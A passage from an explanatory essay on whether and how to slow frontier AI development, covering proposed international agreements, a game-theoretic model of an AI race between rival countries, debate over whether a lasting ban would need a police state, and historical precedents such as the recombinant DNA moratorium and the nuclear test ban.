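One of the agreements he suggests is Plan S, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, with no fixed end date. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them. The other agreement, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project and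 also depends on international coordination.

Amodei expects some agreements with rival states to be much easier than others, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press story. He thinks a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest. The speed limit would cause the most delay, but he considers it the least likely of the three.

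### Whether rivals have to race

Grace thinks even a couple of years' delay could matter. Researchers would get more done, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion might shift enough to extend the delay. Grace argues that people dismiss slowing down too quickly, some because they assume that a temporary delay is worthless or that a rule is useless if it misses one project.

Grace also doubts that commercial incentives are as irresistible as people suppose. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939. Penicillin is weaker evidence about AI, because people neglected it, whereas companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

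The usual objection is that a country that slows down loses an arms race. Grace replies with a simple game. Each of two countries can build powerful AI, at a cost of one unit, or hold back. If either builds, there is an even chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive, a country that built alone takes ten units from the other. One country's average results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
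|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **It builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both delay AI development, neither gains by ending its delay alone, so they need trust and information more than a world government.

The result depends on the chance of catastrophe. With the same payoffs and a chance below 45%, a country does best by building, whether or not its rival builds. Above 90%, it does best by never building. Grace's numbers are made up, and extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the price of building an AI system. Correcting for that would lower the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because once a rival builds, a country faces the same risk of extinction whether or not it builds too. The game still shows why leaders who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether they are in a race. Amodei thinks good choices can make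 the risk very small, so he can consistently want democracies to stay ahead.

Grace considers some arguments that a country might do better to slow down later, if safety research is more useful when researchers can study advanced systems and the country can give up its lead only once. Grace thinks either waiting or slowing down now could turn out to be better. With a lead of only six or seven months, the United States would have little room for error in the timing.

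### A ban that lasts

Matthew Barnett, who expected safety regulation to come more or less by default, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably fail without a worldwide police state. The AI researcher Nora Belrose feared that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Jeffrey Heninger quotes both in his AI Impacts essay on technologies that regulation has stalled.

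They worry that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let someone build a dangerous system at home. A single fast chip would need more than 3,000 years to train a model that reaches California's compute threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after about seven years that chip could train an equally capable model in one year. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips as well as large data centres.

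Heninger answers that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause because investors and researchers would move to other industries. American nuclear engineering declined in this way after reactor orders stopped, and this did not require a police state.

He also thinks ordinary law could cover most of the research. Governments can prosecute people who live in their territory as well as people who do the research there. At several stages of making advanced chips, only one or a few companies in the world can do the work, so a treaty would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. And it is easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it, because the first inventor has to find out whether it works at all.

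Heninger doubts that force would do much to sustain a ban for 1,000 years, because each generation has to persuade the next to keep an institution going, and even a police state would collapse if its own elite stopped believing in it. Barnett had accepted that ordinary regulation might achieve a 50-year pause, so the two disagree less about the next few decades than about the distant future.

Heninger's argument is weaker when applied to China. He relies on the idea that innovation seldom moves abroad when one country suppresses it, but China's AI industry already exists and is only months behind, so development could continue there without having to move. His reply to the police-state objection works better if China also takes part in the regulation. Even then, a country could break the agreement. The Soviet Union, one of his own examples, signed a treaty against biological weapons and went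 on developing them, because the treaty had no means of inspection.

### Which past delays carry over

The limits on looms, trains and docks show that local rules rarely stop development elsewhere, but little else about how to delay frontier AI. Similar rules for lawyers or call centres probably wouldn't stop AI development either.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA is a closer match, because scientists working on the technology asked for it, as AI companies have asked for a slowdown. It lasted seven months, longer than any training pause in 2026. But those scientists competed mainly for discoveries, while AI companies are commercial rivals. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that such rivals rarely restrain themselves, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic is now a listed company,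 so if it holds back, it has to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders.

Nuclear power stalled for decades in the United States, and part of that experience could apply to AI. A data centre, like a reactor, takes years to build, and each new requirement adds delay and interest costs. But a model takes only months to train, so changing the rules partway through would waste far less than it would with a reactor. American utilities also gave up fairly modest profits when they stopped ordering reactors. AI companies and their investors expect far larger profits, so they would fight regulation harder.

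The ban on open-air nuclear tests is the best precedent for an agreement between military rivals, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants a long delay. It lasted because each side could continue testing underground. A treaty that let both countries continue their most useful AI research might last too, but it would not delay that research much. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a training run produces nothing like the fallout that carries evidence of a nuclear test across borders.

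The speed of AI development weakens every national precedent for delaying a technology. The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years, and Europe went more than five without approving a new GM crop. An American pause on AI of either length would far outlast the country's lead over China, so after about the first year it would mostly change which country built the next system.

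*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about international limits, but points out that frontier research depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. This makes restraint easier than it was in most of the cases above, because a few governments could control that supply if they agreed to. Their power over it will weaken as China makes more of its own advanced chips and as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
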